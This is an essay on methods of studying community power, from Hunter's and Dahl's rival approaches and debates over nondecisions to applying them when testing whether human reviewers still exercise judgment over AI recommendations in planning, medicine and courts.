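Critics of the reputational method said that it recorded opinions about power, which might come from gossip, newspaper publicity or a confusion of status with power. *Who Rules in Local Communities* (Rice, 1982) collects their objections. Nelson Polsby, a student of Dahl's, asked how Hunter knew how many "top leaders" there were, or that his judges had identified them correctly. If a researcher asks for ten names, people will supply ten, however many leaders the town has. The political scientists Victor Jones and Herbert Kaufman objected that Hunter never showed that Atlanta would have run differently without its elite. This is the most serious objection, because a researcher can't learn from people's reputations what would have happened without them.

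But Hunter's list of names held up well. M. Kent Jennings studied Atlanta again, and his list of reputed leaders, published in 1964, included 23 of Hunter's top 27. Jennings also traced decisions and found that most people with a reputation for influence had been influential in at least one area. Domhoff calls this a complete vindication of Hunter, while Rice cites the same study as evidence against Hunter's elitism. The two readings are partly compatible, because Hunter's method could find influential people without showing that they dominated every issue or acted as a group.

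The results of the decision method depend on which decisions the researcher picks. Polsby proposed choosing those that affect the most people and redistribute the most resources. Domhoff argues that the school decisions Dahl studied were too minor to reveal much. A Board of Finance, drawn mostly from the business community, recommended the tax rate and budget estimates. The elected aldermen could raise the recommended tax rate but not lower it, and could cut the estimates but not increase them. A school official could therefore win an argument about teacher promotions and still have little say over how much the schools could spend.

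The findings also depend on when a study starts. Domhoff searched archives that Dahl had not used and concluded that downtown business and Yale had backed urban renewal earlier and more intensely than anyone else. By 1957, when Dahl began his research, Mayor Lee's team ran the programme and gave its earlier supporters little credit. Domhoff accepts that Lee was very important in carrying it out, so the dispute is mainly about who started it. In Dahl's files, Domhoff also found an interview in which a renewal official said that nothing got done in New Haven without the agreement of its largest bank. Dahl's assistant noted that this sounded like a quotation from Hunter.

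Bachrach and Baratz objected more broadly that both methods miss issues that never come up for decision. Even when an issue does come up, the decision method works best when people disagree openly, because researchers can't count a veto that nobody needs to use.

Rice notes that sociologists tended to use the reputational method and find elites, while political scientists tended to trace decisions and find competing groups. But when L. Vaughn Blankenship used both methods in two small communities in New York State, the results overlapped considerably. So some of the disagreement was about how to describe a small group of leaders whom both methods could find.

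### Dahl's measure of power

Four years before the New Haven book, Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, had defined the quantity that he thought such studies should try to estimate. A has power over B, he wrote, to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. In symbols:

M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

where P is a probability and M, from the German *Macht*, is the amount of power.

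Suppose a council approves 14 of the 20 building projects that the chamber of commerce campaigns for, and 8 of 20 similar projects on which the chamber stays silent. The chamber's M is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If a residents' association wins approval for 9 of 20 projects when it campaigns and 8 of 20 when it doesn't, its M is 0.05. An M of zero means no power, and an M of 1 means that A always gets B to do something B would never have done otherwise. M is negative when A's request makes B less likely to do what A wants. Dahl's example is a son who always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay at home and mow the lawn.

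This is close to Barry's "decisiveness", the difference that trying makes. It also doesn't depend on what A intends, so it is easy to apply to software, although Dahl confined power to relations among people.

To apply the definition, a researcher must establish that A acted before B responded, which is harder than it sounds. Dahl describes a company president who announces policies that everyone obeys. An investigator then discovers that the head of sales suggested every one of them. The decisions must also be comparable. Dahl asks whether a professor who can make ten students attend a Friday exam has more power than a police force that can stop half of the illegal parking on nearby streets, and says the researcher can't answer without deciding how to weigh one against the other. An average of M across schools, taxes and zoning would depend on the same kind of weighting but hide it.

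### Winners who ask only for what they can get

Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank 34 United States senators by their influence between 1946 and 1954. They wanted to compare what the Senate did when a senator worked for a bill, worked against it or did nothing. No record of this existed, so they used the senators' votes instead.

That substitution created what Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. A senator with no opinions might guess how the majority will vote and vote the same way. If the guesses are always right, every bill the senator supports passes and every bill the senator opposes fails. Subtracting the pass rate for opposed bills from the pass rate for supported bills gives 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible score, even though the senator has no influence. A "satellite", who copies a powerful colleague, gets the same score as that colleague.

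The president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass poses the same difficulty. Political scientists call it the problem of anticipated reactions, in which people adjust what they ask for to what they expect others to accept. If a mayor proposes only what the bankers will tolerate, anyone counting victories would credit them all to the mayor. No one could calculate the bankers' M directly either, because there would be no cases in which they acted.

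Mayor Lee's account of his allies illustrates the ambiguity. In *Through A Glass Darkly*, Stone and Whelan quote him calling them "the biggest set of muscles in New Haven", because they controlled wealth, industries and banks. He might have been a strong mayor who had recruited useful supporters, or a mayor who could do little without their consent. According to Stone and Whelan, Dahl assumed that decision outcomes indicate power and left that assumption, among others, largely unexamined.

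Anticipation can also hide the influence of weaker groups. When Atlanta's businessmen dropped an idea because they expected the public to resist it, the public affected policy without knowing about the idea. Dahl counted such effects as indirect influence, but he also recognised that leaders shape the preferences they respond to. He thought the resulting ambiguity about who influences whom was "probably impossible to resolve satisfactorily at present" by direct evidence.

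Researchers can reduce the problem by looking at drafts and abandoned proposals as well as final votes. They can also wait for the bankers to change their minds. If the mayor's proposals soon change in the same direction, without any public argument, the bankers probably had influence all along, unless some outside event changed both the bankers' views and the mayor's.

### Comparing 29 issues in Lawrence

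Dahl's critics could say that he had picked the wrong decisions. In *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power*, Schumaker (1991) responded by studying a much larger set of 29 issues that arose in Lawrence, Kansas, between 1977 and 1987. These included routine matters and "nonissues" as well as controversies. He interviewed 239 participants, and more than 2,000 citizens answered survey questions.

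For each issue, Schumaker measured the preferences of elected representatives, officials, notables, group leaders, activists and ordinary citizens, along with the change in policy. This let him compare how often each group got what it wanted across very different issues. He also used reputational rankings of the city's notables from 1983 and 1985, so the study combined the rival methods of studying decisions and studying reputations.

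One of the issues was a plan to replace an old toy factory with a car park. The city commission went ahead despite a petition with 500 signatures and one commissioner's opposition. An observer using Dahl's method would see the commission defeat the factory's owner and some activists. Schumaker's survey also showed that 58 per cent of citizens with informed and clear preferences opposed the car park. In another dispute, over whether to dismiss the city manager, 70 per cent of the citizens who knew about it wanted to keep him, and he stayed. But 70 per cent of citizens had never heard of a third issue, a proposal to restrict building on 700 lots in one neighbourhood, so there was hardly any public preference to compare the result with.

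Schumaker judged Lawrence fairly favorably. He found that economic elites, bureaucrats and activists had less power than elected representatives and citizens. Advantaged groups usually beat disadvantaged ones, though he thought these inequalities had at least arguably legitimate explanations. Some reviewers wondered why he had called his pluralism "critical".

His main improvement was to measure what people wanted even if they took no part in the decision. Knowing what they wanted still doesn't show that they influenced the decision. Citizens who agreed with the commission about the city manager might have got the same result if nobody had consulted them, which Barry would call luck. To show influence, a researcher would need cases in which opinion changed, or groups that differed in how hard they pressed, with other conditions similar.

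### Using these methods where AI advises

For the council that uses an AI system to assess planning applications, Polsby's criteria would lead a researcher to the largest projects, but councillors are most likely to study those themselves. The sample should therefore include routine applications chosen at random. It should also cover who bought the system, who set its criteria and who approved each update, because these decisions can constrain later ones, as New Haven's Board of Finance constrained its schools. The sample should begin before the system arrived, or the researcher may credit whoever was in charge when the study started.

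For each decision, the researcher would record:

- what officials, councillors, applicants and residents wanted before they saw the system's recommendation
- where the winning option first appeared, and when
- what the system recommended, and what people changed
- who objected, on what grounds, and with what result
- which proposals somebody withdrew or rewrote in advance, and why.

Stone and Whelan warn that local politics relies heavily on tacit understandings that leave little trace on paper. Software logs could help establish when drafts and edits were made, but they won't record what an official thought before opening the file, so someone has to ask the official at the time.

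With such records, Dahl's measure could show whether residents still influence the council's decisions. Suppose that before the system arrived, the council refused 50 per cent of applications to which residents objected and 20 per cent of the rest, so that the residents' M was 0.30. Five years later the figures are 24 and 20 per cent, and M has fallen to 0.04. The fall could mean that residents have lost influence, or the system may have led developers to fix serious faults before applying, leaving residents with only minor complaints. To find out which, independent planners could grade the strength of the objections without knowing the outcomes. If strong objections used to succeed and now fail, better applications do not explain the fall.

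The influence of the system itself is harder to measure, since a high acceptance rate could mean either that the system recommends what officials would have decided anyway or that officials follow whatever it recommends. Domhoff says that Dahl's probability equations never proved useful, and Dahl conceded that the data needed to apply them to the Senate were unlikely to exist. A council is better placed, because it can decide some randomly chosen cases without AI and compare the results.

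Asking insiders who holds power is less promising here than it was in Atlanta. Hunter's informants knew who mattered because they had met these people, sat on committees with them and watched them get their way. Insiders have no comparable experience of influence that lies in a ranking rule or a default setting. If asked to name the ten most powerful people in planning, they would probably include the chief planner, even one who had not departed from the system's advice in years. They might also make the opposite mistake and credit a much-publicised system that everyone ignores in practice. Insiders would be more useful if researchers asked them who can change the system's criteria, when someone last did so, and which decisions came out differently afterwards.

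## Do the people who approve AI recommendations still decide?

Officials, doctors, managers and judges increasingly receive recommendations from AI systems and then approve or reject them. The decision method suits this arrangement because the system makes a proposal, a person has the formal right to refuse it, and the software records both the proposal and the person's response. Regulators also rely on this arrangement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interpret, disregard and reverse what the systems produce. Being able to do these things does not ensure that people do them when they should.

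The usual statistic is the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that humans change. It is 100 per cent minus the acceptance rate, so it has the same weakness. Planners who override 3 per cent of recommendations may be catching every error, or may be changing a file only when an applicant phones to complain. A falling rate may mean that the system has improved, or that the planners have developed what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying attention. A high rate can reflect good judgment or prejudice against the machine.

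### What would the reviewer have decided alone?

The most direct test is to withhold the advice in some randomly chosen cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether arrested people must pay cash bail or can go free on a signature. A scoring formula that uses age and criminal history produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it in only about half of the roughly 1,900 hearings.

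The judge's decision matched the recommendation 75.5 per cent of the time when the judge saw it and 69.9 per cent when the judge did not, so the advice raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. If the judge either followed the advice or decided independently, the reliance share (ε) was about 0.19. The judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the advice, although the formula recommended it in more than a third. The advice seems to have had more effect on who was given cash bail than on how many people were.

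This comes close to Dahl's measure of power because it compares what the same person does with and without the influence. But a judge who sees the formula's recommendations at some hearings may learn what it tends to recommend and apply that at the others, which would make reliance look smaller than it is.

A cheaper method is to record a person's decision, show them the advice and record their decision again. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology, who answered 16 questions each. They then saw the answer and sources of an AI assistant called CORA and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

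When the physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 64.3 per cent of the time. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6 per cent of the time (31 of 48 cases). If they had approved everything, these rates would have been 100 per cent and zero, so they were using some judgment.

That judgment failed mostly when a wrong answer seemed well sourced. Physicians who thought a cited source supported CORA's wrong answer gave up their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, since a physician who already found the answer convincing might have been more likely to see support for it in the sources.

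*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used a similar design in pathology, where experts judged whether more or less than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer 67 times after seeing the AI's estimate, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, but when experts made them, it made their estimates less accurate.

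*Stuck on Suggestions* reports this as a rate of about 7 per cent for *automation bias*, the tendency to trust automated output too much and discount evidence against it. That rate is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was correct, so it is not comparable with the 35 per cent in the dermatology study, where physicians gave way to wrong advice in 17 of 48 cases. As a share of all assessments, the dermatology figure would be 2 per cent. The right denominator is the number of cases with wrong advice, because only those cases can show whether a reviewer resists it.

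In both experiments, people had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which few offices ask of their staff. Mitchell and colleagues point to research on anchoring, in which people agree more with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. Before-and-after studies may therefore understate reliance in offices where the AI system writes the first draft. A council could check for this by hiding the AI recommendation in one file out of twenty until the planner has written down a view.

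### Planting errors

In a *seeded-error test*, researchers put known mistakes into AI output to see whether the human reviewer catches them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one such test, conducted in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using and evaluating AI, diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

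The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If all the harm fell on the three flawed cases, it amounted to about 28 points on each. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell from it whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises an experiment with 223 health professionals which suggests that it can be, because incorrect AI advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

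Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier test by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

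A system that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases would not stay in use for long, so these results can't be applied directly to hospitals. Rarer errors might be easier to spot because they stand out, or harder because people have stopped looking for them. A realistic test would plant few errors, so it would have to run for a long time to collect enough of them for a precise estimate. If planners caught 12 out of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent.

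Whether reviewers catch an error also depends on what kind of error it is. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers might do better, but a planning report that omits the school next door can look complete to anyone who hasn't visited the site. Litvak didn't count false alarms, but a test of people should include them, because a planner who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error without reading anything.

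### Time spent and the ability to explain

Software can easily log how long a reviewer spends on each case. Very short times can show that the reviewer didn't read the material, since nobody can read a 40-page assessment in 20 seconds. Other times are hard to interpret. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model took 519 seconds per case and the others took 565, a difference that could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial in which physicians using GPT-4 took longer and scored higher than those without it.

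A reviewer's times are more useful when compared with one another. A careful reader should slow down when a file is difficult or contains a planted error, so equal times for sound and flawed files suggest that the contents don't affect the review. A reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute for measuring time or accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

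Another approach is to ask reviewers to predict what the system will do. *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests that people are more disempowered if they are less able to predict important features of a system's behaviour. A researcher could show a planner a file without the recommendation, ask for a prediction, then move the proposed chimney 200 metres closer to the school and ask again. A planner who knows what the system responds to has a better chance of noticing when it goes wrong. But a planner can predict a recommendation without having any control over it, and a system that is better than its reviewers will sometimes surprise them.

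Explanations supplied by the system may only make its advice more persuasive. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the harm. Reviewers can also repeat the system's reasons without considering them. A more revealing test would be to ask reviewers what fact would have led them to refuse, and then give them a file that contains it.

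### Does human review improve the result?

In Dane County, following the formula in every case would have led to more mistakes than the judge made, with or without the advice, mainly because the formula recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. Showing the judge the recommendation did not improve the judge's accuracy. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed an algorithm. These judges appear to have made better use of details in the case reports, such as homelessness or aggravating circumstances. The sample was small, but a plausible reason human review can help is that people sometimes have information that the system lacks.

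The dermatology study suggests the opposite. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA's answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. After reviewing those answers, the physicians were right in 82.6 per cent. They would have scored about five percentage points higher by approving everything. CORA was running on Llama 4 Scout, a model well behind the best of 2026. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA argues that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it usually also does better than the two together.

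So a test of accuracy and a test of control can give opposite results. The physicians who kept their own answers were still deciding, and on balance their patients would have been worse off as a result. A hospital might reasonably ask them to override CORA less often. That would be willing delegation as long as the hospital kept checking CORA's results and could stop using it.

### The MIT study of companies

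EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (October 2026) discussed the forecast of gradual disempowerment alongside a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of more than 20 companies, in which employees had moved into supervisory roles. The study, Armstrong and Shah's *Humans in the Loop* (April 2026), drew on interviews that they and their colleagues conducted between 2023 and 2025 at companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. They found that workers who used generative AI were doing less of the work themselves and more checking. For example, doctors edited drafted replies to patients' messages, and one insurer planned for its field agents to review risk assessments that they used to compile.

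This is useful evidence about which tasks people perform, but not about who decides. Armstrong and Shah do not report override rates, counts of errors caught or any measure of the quality of decisions. Many interviewees were managers, who may not know how carefully their staff read the drafts. The companies were mostly large and long established, and AI agents came up only near the end of the research. Armstrong and Shah also found no consistent change in the skills the work required.

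The word "supervisory" also covers very different jobs. Armstrong and Shah compare operators of nuclear plants, who have demanding and well-paid work, with people who do the tedious work of checking AI-generated text all day. Companies at first judged an AI tool by how many employees used it, and many later judged it by the hours it saved. Neither measure would have shown which kind of job they were creating. Armstrong and Shah warn that in many organisations nobody is likely to challenge an employee's AI-assisted analysis or trace an error back to its source. They suggest random extra checks, like those at airport security.

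### Tests that resemble the job

A commenter under *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that planting errors tests only for failures someone expected. It also ignores why an organisation may not act on a problem a reviewer has noticed, such as fear of liability or slowness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes a related criticism, that much of the research consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. A better test would have to run inside a real organisation.

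To find unexpected errors, the council could have outsiders re-examine a random sample of approved applications in depth. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep a similar record of AI-generated research and development work, noting whether a human reviewed each output, what defects it had and when somebody found them. The planted errors were too easy to spot if planners catch 80 per cent of them but only 30 per cent of the genuine errors that outsiders later uncover.

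Workload is easier to include. The council should put the errors in the ordinary queue, and could vary at random whether a planner receives 10 or 40 files on a given day. It should also repeat the test over the years, because Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation weakens the skills reviewers need.

A planner may be blamed personally for a mistaken override, but can point to the system after approving its mistake. Researchers could interview planners in confidence soon after each planted error to learn whether they noticed it and kept quiet. They could also give some planners, chosen at random, a written promise that nobody will discipline them for an override made in good faith. If those planners report more errors than the rest, the rest were probably keeping quiet about some they had noticed.

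The test should measure the time until somebody corrects the error, so that it captures slow responses. Suppose planners notice 80 per cent of planted errors and report three quarters of those, and the council acts in time on half of the reports. Only 30 per cent of the errors are then corrected before they would have taken effect, although the office would have scored 80 per cent on a test of the planners' attention alone. The organisers would have to intercept every planted error before it reached a real permit. They should also tell staff that tests take place, without saying when. This will make people more careful, so the results will apply only to the office while it is being tested, which is a reason to make the testing permanent.

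Even a score of 30 per cent would not prove that the town had lost influence, because the council might have delegated routine permits on purpose and kept control through audits. Some of the planted recommendations should therefore contain no factual mistake but break a recently adopted policy, such as the ban on night shifts. If neither the planners nor the auditors notice these, a change in what residents want no longer affects the decisions. The researchers should then show the council its score and return a year later to see whether the council has changed anything.

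## How can anyone find issues that never come up for decision?

Planting errors and withholding advice can test only decisions that reach a reviewer. If complaints about smoke never get onto the council's agenda, planners could check every file perfectly and still do nothing about the smoke. To study such a case, a researcher has to explain why something did not happen, and political scientists in the 1960s and 1970s disagreed about whether this was possible.

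### Safe issues

In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz argued that Dahl's study of New Haven gave too little weight to anticipated reactions. Dahl saw the citizens' committee on urban renewal as a rubber stamp, but it might have been so powerful that Mayor Lee never proposed anything it would object to.

Bachrach and Baratz built on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1960 that "organization is the mobilization of bias". He meant that the rules, habits and values of any organisation make some conflicts easy to raise and others hard. A council that discusses only complaints backed by a technical study will hear from developers more often than from tenants, even if nobody designed the rule for that purpose. People who benefit from such arrangements can have power without winning any arguments, because only issues that Bachrach and Baratz called "safe" come up.

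Bachrach and Baratz illustrated this in 1963 with "Springdale", a small rural town that the sociologists Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman had studied. The school administrators had serious grievances but kept them to themselves, because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that few of its leaders were professionals, and that the town traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote. Rejecting a request from them would have been a decision, but the board never received one.

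Researchers can observe a grievance and the rules that discourage people from raising it, as Vidich and Bensman did. Critics objected that no one can observe an event that didn't happen, and Bachrach and Baratz agreed that a *nondecision*, a practice that keeps a challenge from reaching the point of decision, is invisible in itself.

Bachrach and Baratz's *Power and Poverty* (1970), which Lukes discusses in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), lists several points at which a demand can fail. People may never voice it, or may voice it only in private. Someone may stop it before it reaches the body that could act on it. Officials may also weaken a favourable decision when they carry it out. For example, a town could vote for a strict rule on smoke but never send an inspector to enforce it.

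Bachrach and Baratz also wrote in the book that if investigators find no grievance, open or hidden, they must presume that people agree with how things are. They thought that political analysts could not tell whether such agreement was genuine, and suggested that the question might be one for a philosopher. Their method therefore looks for agenda control but not for the shaping of what people want.

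### A procedure for researchers

*Two Faces of Power* ends with a research procedure, which reverses the usual order of work:

1. Study the institution's mobilisation of bias, meaning its dominant values, myths, procedures and "rules of the game".
2. Find out which people or groups gain from that bias, if any, and which are at a disadvantage.
3. Examine how far, and by what means, those who gain from the existing arrangements influence the values and rules that keep decisions to safe issues. One example is the unanimity rule of New York City's Board of Estimate.
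4. Only then trace particular decisions, as Dahl did, using the earlier findings to tell "key" decisions from routine ones.

The order matters because Dahl's method starts from issues that have already attracted politicians' attention. Lukes argues that researchers who start there reproduce the bias of the system they are studying. Dahl concluded that almost any dissatisfied group in New Haven could find a spokesman among the politically active, but Lukes says he looked only at groups that had gained entry to the political system, not at any that had tried and failed.

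The procedure has a gap at the third step. A unanimity rule gives every member a veto, but the rule's existence doesn't show that it kept any particular proposal off the agenda. The members might have had no interest in the proposal even under majority rule. A researcher would need to know what would have happened under different arrangements, and the procedure includes no method for working that out.

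### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson found a way to identify such issues in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), where he asked why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. As Lukes recounts, Crenson first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor residents' social characteristics could fully explain the differences between cities. He then compared two neighbouring Indiana steel cities that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962.

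Several steel companies operated in East Chicago, which had no strong party organisation when it passed its ordinance. Gary had a strong party organisation and a single dominant employer, US Steel, which had built the city and made it prosperous.

For a long time nobody in Gary raised the issue of air pollution, because people expected US Steel to oppose them. When activists did try, the company would not take a clear position. One activist recalled that its executives would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. "If only there had been a fight," he said, something might have been accomplished. The issue finally emerged largely because the state or federal government threatened to act. Even then, US Steel seldom intervened in the discussions, yet it influenced the content of the ordinance. Crenson concluded that the company's "mere reputation for power,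 unsupported by acts of power" had been enough to keep the issue from emerging.

Someone using the decision method would have missed most of this. US Steel neither proposed nor vetoed any policy, so it would have scored close to zero on Dahl's test of direct influence. It also would not meet Bachrach and Baratz's own strict definition of power, unless fear of what the company might do counts as a response to a threat.

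Crenson next tested his explanation using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. He measured industry's power by its reputation among these leaders, much as Hunter had done in Atlanta. Air pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power, and it was also less likely to become one where industry kept silent about it.

In Crenson's explanation, officials' opinions about industry's power are a cause of their inaction, so the objection critics had made to Hunter, that reputations are only opinions, has less force. If officials believe that a company could ruin the town, the belief will deter them even if it is false, so asking them about it is a sensible way to measure the cause. But the causation could run the other way. Leaders in a city that had never discussed its smoke might infer from that silence that industry must be powerful, and the interviews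 would show the same pattern.

Crenson also explained why it is hard to get clean air onto the agenda. The benefits are spread thinly over everyone, while industry pays most of the costs and so has a strong reason to resist. Party leaders gain little from the issue because they prefer benefits they can hand to particular supporters. He found that issues compete with one another, and that cities preoccupied with industrial development tended to ignore dirty air, so a group that campaigned for new factories could push pollution off the agenda without mentioning it.

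### Why compare similar places?

Lukes argues that any claim about power implies a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. In an open conflict, the counterfactual is easy to identify. If residents demand a smoke ordinance and the company defeats it, we can assume that without the company they would have got the ordinance, or at least kept asking for it. When nobody demands anything, the researcher needs evidence from elsewhere. For Gary, that evidence comes from East Chicago, where similar people breathing similar air did get their city to act.

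This comparison works only as far as the two cities were alike in everything else that mattered. The most serious difference is jobs. Lukes thinks it hardly disputable that people would rather not be poisoned, provided that cleaner air does not mean unemployment. A steelworker who lost a job in East Chicago might find another at a rival mill, while one in Gary had fewer places to go. Some Gary residents may have weighed the smoke against their wages and decided to put up with it. But the company's silence left them guessing how an ordinance would affect their jobs and wages, so even a careful choice might have rested on an exaggerated fear. A researcher could check whether East Chicago lost steel jobs after 1949, and whether people in Gary knew if it had.

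Gary's party organisation might also explain the delay, since Crenson found that strong parties generally hindered the issue. But he also found that where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because the party could use the issue to bargain for industry's support. If Gary followed this pattern, its party should have shortened the delay, which makes the company a more likely cause.

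A single pair of cities also can't show which of them is unusual. Perhaps East Chicago was early and Gary was ordinary. *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio* (Szymanski, 2025) reports that the number of city and county air pollution agencies in the United States grew from 55 in 1940 to 82 in 1950, and that few of them employed more than two people. The 51-city survey is important partly because it doesn't depend on either city being typical.

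Szymanski's comparison of two states shows that a long delay can occur without a dominant company. New Jersey and Ohio were both densely populated and heavily industrial, and officials in both feared that strict rules would drive businesses away. New Jersey set up a statewide programme in 1954, and Ohio created its first state agency in 1967. This 13-year gap matches the one between East Chicago and Gary. Szymanski attributes it mainly to history. Ohio's cities had founded smoke agencies early in the century, and policymakers worked around these instead of replacing them, while New Jersey could design a state agency almost from scratch.

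Ohio had been a pioneer in fighting smoke, so pollution was already a public issue there, and Szymanski's explanation doesn't apply directly to Gary. But it does show that the date of a law is a poor measure of suppression. The date when people first raised the issue in public would be a better measure, since an issue can be on the agenda for decades before the government deals with it effectively.

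### An infinity of things that did not happen

Polsby raised the best-known objection in 1963. He argued that for every event, there are infinitely many alternatives that did not occur. A town that failed to regulate smoke also failed to build an opera house and to ban bicycles, and someone has to decide which of these failures matters. Polsby would accept as relevant the outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and did not get, but he thought the decision method had a reasonable chance of finding these if people openly pursued them. He would not accept a list drawn up by outsiders. He argued elsewhere that if researchers may overrule what people say they want, no evidence could prove the researchers wrong.

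Lukes answers that the difficulty of proving someone has used power is not evidence that nobody has. This is true, but it still leaves us not knowing whether anyone has. Crenson's study contains a better answer. He avoided the infinite list of possible issues by starting with one harm, which exists whatever residents or researchers think of it, and asking why some places had dealt with it and others had not.

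Polsby's objection still applies when the harm itself is a matter of political opinion. One researcher may see low business taxes as a suppressed issue where another sees a sensible policy that nobody minds. The objection also applies to researchers who look at twenty neglected problems and report only the one that fits their theory.

### When every outcome confirms the theory

In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, Wolfinger (1971) wrote that nobody, including Bachrach and Baratz, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. He thought this was because the idea relied on unrealistic assumptions about politics and required data that were difficult or impossible to collect. He also thought that even the data researchers could get would not support sensible conclusions about who had power.

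Wolfinger's most damaging criticism is of how *Power and Poverty* defines a nondecision, as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. He remarked that, by this definition, decision-makers commit a nondecision every time they win. In Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz had counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. They also included a business association's warm support for racial integration, on the grounds that it widened the division between middle-class and militant black residents. If opposing a group and helping it are both signs of suppression, nothing the city did could have been evidence against the theory.

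Wolfinger added that Bachrach and Baratz had not followed their own procedure. They had surveyed Baltimore's residents but hardly used the results, and their book did not describe who gained and who lost from the city's policies. He later wrote in *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* that he and another political scientist, Frederick Frey, agreed that the procedure was inadequate.

He also noticed that fear of other people's reactions does not always protect the powerful. In Springdale, the village board adopted some measures because it feared that supporters of those measures would otherwise run candidates against it. In Seattle, most of the big businessmen whom one study had identified as the "power structure" favoured a law to weaken trade unions but were afraid to say so publicly, and the measure failed. Researchers should therefore look at who is keeping quiet on each side of an issue.

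If a theory predicts that people will protest about smoke and they don't, Wolfinger said, we cannot tell whether someone has used power to stop them or the theory is wrong. This objection defeats any study of a single town where nobody protested. It is weaker against a comparison of towns, because a theory that correctly predicts protest in East Chicago and in many similar cities is less likely to be wrong about Gary. Wolfinger himself cited Andrew McFarland's suggestion that comparing places might identify such non-events.

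In a footnote, Wolfinger compares the size of New Haven's urban renewal programme with those of other cities. On one measure, New Haven had about $790 per resident in 1966, against an average of about $54 for all cities. So the committee of notables can hardly have held back Mayor Lee's programme. But its members may have wanted renewal as much as he did, and the figures can't show whether he avoided other proposals that they would have disliked, such as higher taxes on business property.

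### Blocked on purpose, or blocked by the rules?

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that Bachrach and Baratz had confused covert control with a general mobilisation of bias. An official who hides a complaint about smoke to protect the factory is exercising covert control. A rule that every complaint needs a technical study is an example of mobilisation of bias. The official has a target, whereas the rule may obstruct everybody, including a council leader who wants to complain about the factory next door to her house. Debnam thought researchers could find covert control by studying decisions in the ordinary way, and so did not need a new concept.

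He credited Crenson with ingenuity but complained that the 51-city study treated the cities as "statistical artifacts" rather than as communities. He also held that researchers can learn about power in a community from a failure to act only if they can show that the failure was intentional.

In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), Bachrach and Baratz replied that Debnam had contradicted himself by saying both that ordinary methods could observe these acts and that the acts were non-events, which nobody can observe. But they also suspected that their own idea of an "interest" was too narrow to explain towns where nobody dissents even in private, and that relying on what people themselves see as their interests might have been a mistake. They praised both Crenson and Lukes on this point.

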